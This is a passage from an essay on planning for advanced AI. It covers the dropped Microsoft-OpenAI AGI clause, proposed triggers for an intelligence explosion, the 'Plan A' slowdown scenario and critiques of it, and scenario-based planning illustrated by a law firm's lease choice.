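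They also changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached. As Sweezy (2026) recounts in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, the decision first belonged to OpenAI's board. That meant OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first.

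On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the clause. Under the terms Microsoft published, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft also keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

Just over four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, and Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.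 Under the old clause, the panel might have had to rule on a claim this vague while the two companies disputed the answer.

The new contract does almost what Shlegeris advised against. If Brockman is right that the AGI era has begun, OpenAI has committed to specific payments after AGI. Even if he is wrong, the payments are due whether or not AGI arrives before 2030. The companies evidently preferred a known date to an argument about AGI. The arrangement will work as long as both companies, the courts and the dollar still exist in 2030. That seems a reasonable bet over four years, though it would be a poor one over forty.

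Other proposed triggers are also hard to define. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. People could disagree about whether that has already happened. Agents at OpenAI were doing about three-quarters of the labour in August if it is measured in hours, but someone who counted only whole jobs might say that AI had automated very few.

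The paper also suggests that limits on claiming resources in space could begin when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. This example is better because statisticians already measure economies and would probably come close to agreeing on whether the threshold had been reached.

A measurable trigger can still come too late. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who doubts that superintelligence is near promised to support some international agreement on AI if AI pushed economic growth above 10 percent a year, put more than 20 percent of workers out of a job, or posed far worse security threats than it had so far. The first two conditions are clear enough to hold the commenter to. But AI could speed up its own development inside a few companies well before either was met, and a treaty takes years to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home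 insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door.

The newest proposal of this kind comes from OpenAI's Brockman and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Someone would need to measure each step and have the power to refuse the next. OpenAI and Microsoft took six years to agree to use an independent judge for their own contract, and abandoned the idea six months later.

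### A schedule for the next fourteen years

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that describes what its authors think governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) sums up the advice as slowing everything down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, goes through the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

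- In the late 2020s the United States and China agree to track down the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The authors expect to find 98.5 percent of them.
- In the early 2030s companies train stronger AI, up to a limit that both countries raise together. AI becomes able to do most office jobs, and each person gets a yearly dividend that grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.
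- In the mid-2030s progress stops at about the level of the top human geniuses. Huge numbers of these AI systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres.
- Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, they give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human governments still make everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

In this story, AGI in Shlegeris's sense arrives by the mid-2030s, so the 2040 handover comes later. The slowdown would also be a big deal in his sense for almost anyone with a career. In their introduction to an interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox note that only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

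*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that Plan A will "obviously never happen exactly as we laid out". It quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and adds that the Normandy landings also soon departed from their plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz defends the scenario's less likely events by arguing that a future without any unlikely events would be even less likely.

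The later steps are useful because they affect the earlier ones. For example, the agreement between the two countries is meant to last a decade or two, because arms treaties tend to break down and the hidden 1.5 percent of chips could produce a dangerous system after somewhat more than ten years. Chips and methods also keep improving, so eventually anyone could hide enough computing power to cheat. A negotiator can use that target now, because inspections that work for only three years would be inadequate. Engineers can also start on the monitoring equipment, which Alexander expects to take a year or two. Similarly, a company's tentative plan to build a factory in year fifteen can affect what it does earlier.

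Another of Alexander's reasons for publishing a plan this early comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. A government that panicked about AI in 2028 would have little time to work out how to count chips.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. He prefers strategies that keep a government's options open. He also objects to the scenario format, because heavy detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is, and readers can't easily tell predictions from wishes.

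The authors concede that they could have separated predictions from wishes better, but they reject the charge of rigidity. They say that Plan A gives the world ten extra years to experiment with AI and with ways of regulating it. That reply is fair for alignment research, where the plan leaves a lot of room to experiment, but less convincing for the agreement itself. Nearly everything after 2030 depends on the agreement, so most of the later pages would be useless if China refused.

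Krier's other main worry is that governments would abuse the inspection system. He argues that it would catch a country that cheated on the deal but would do little to stop a government from using it against its own people. The authors reply that an American president already has most of these powers, and that publishing the companies' research would spread power more widely. But powers that a president has on paper become easier to use once every data centre has inspectors and monitoring equipment.

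The plan could also do harm if AI progresses slowly. Alexander writes that if the 2040s bring only "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations", he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much. One of his readers replied with a passage from the "normal technology" school, which holds that slow progress and superintelligence need conflicting preparations. Restricting access to powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also leave the market to fewer companies and make ordinary abuses worse. Open-source AI has the opposite effects.

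MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of the preparation they recommend would have little downside if it turned out to be unnecessary. That is true of teaching civil servants to use AI, but not of putting the world's chips under the joint control of two governments.

### Keeping options open

A planner could avoid these problems by stating an aim without the steps to reach it. "Keep our options open" and "avoid irreversible choices" pass Shlegeris's test because they schedule nothing for after AGI. But they could also pass because they offer no guidance, since a minister who adopts either one still has to decide what to do this year.

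The aims are useful when they rule out specific choices. A minister who wants to avoid irreversible choices could refuse to sign a treaty that gives permanent ownership of asteroids to whoever reaches them first, and ask for one that expires after twenty years. An AI company could keep the old version of a system running until the new one had been shown to work. Governments can also set up bodies with the authority to revise earlier decisions, as they did at Bretton Woods.

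Plans can easily include irreversible steps. Plan A, for example, calls for AI companies to publish their research so that outsiders can check it. Unlike closing a data centre, publishing an algorithm can't be reversed. Publication might still be worth it, because secrecy would leave a few companies and officials knowing far more than anyone else. Trying to avoid irreversible choices doesn't settle whether to publish, since a coup made possible by secrecy might be irreversible too.

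If no law limits who may command a robot army, a would-be dictator is as free to do so as anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want firm rules against seizing power to be set now, while almost everyone would still agree to them. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will have more reason to resist.

### Planning for less than AGI

People told to "make no specific plans past AGI" might also stop planning altogether. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in 2024 that organisations with ten-year plans rarely allowed for AI getting better. Believers talked about a superintelligence that would save or doom everyone, while sceptics called it hype, and in his words both "invite you to do no planning at all". He doubted that anyone could plan for a machine god, and thought that people choosing between planning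 for superintelligence and planning for nothing would always choose nothing.

Mollick recommended planning for four futures: AI stops improving, improves steadily, improves exponentially or reaches AGI. Even if AI stopped improving, he argued, organisations would face years of disruption as they learned to use what they already had. AI has since improved beyond its 2024 level, but it could still stall at today's level.

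Planning this way can make a decision easier, because the same choice is often best in several futures. Suppose a law firm can rent its offices for fifteen years at $1 million a year, or for five years at $1.2 million a year with an option to renew at the ordinary price. The short lease costs an extra $1 million over five years. If the firm needs only half the space after year five, the long lease wastes $500,000 a year for ten years, or $5 million. Ignoring interest, the short lease is better if the chance of needing only half the space is more than 20 percent.

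The partners don't have to agree about AGI to use this result. Much weaker AI could halve the number of junior lawyers they need, so they only have to estimate the total chance across all four futures. A partner who expects superintelligence in 2030 and one who expects good legal software could both vote for the short lease. The firm would then have a plan for the next five years and a date for making the next one.

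After Mollick's reply, Shlegeris's advice still holds for plans that can wait, such as the firm's seating chart for 2040. It fails for promises that people can only make beforehand, and for rough schedules that help them choose what to do now. A revised test would therefore apply only to commitments. Before committing to a specific step after a big deal, a planner should ask whether the decision could wait until then. If so, the planner should leave the decision, and the money and authority to act on it, to the people who will be there. Otherwise, the commitment is worth making only if its likely benefit outweighs its likely harm, counting the worlds in which the step would fail. A windfall clause could pass this test, because it costs little and needs only honest accounts and a working court. A promise to share the world with a defeated rival would fail unless someone could enforce it.
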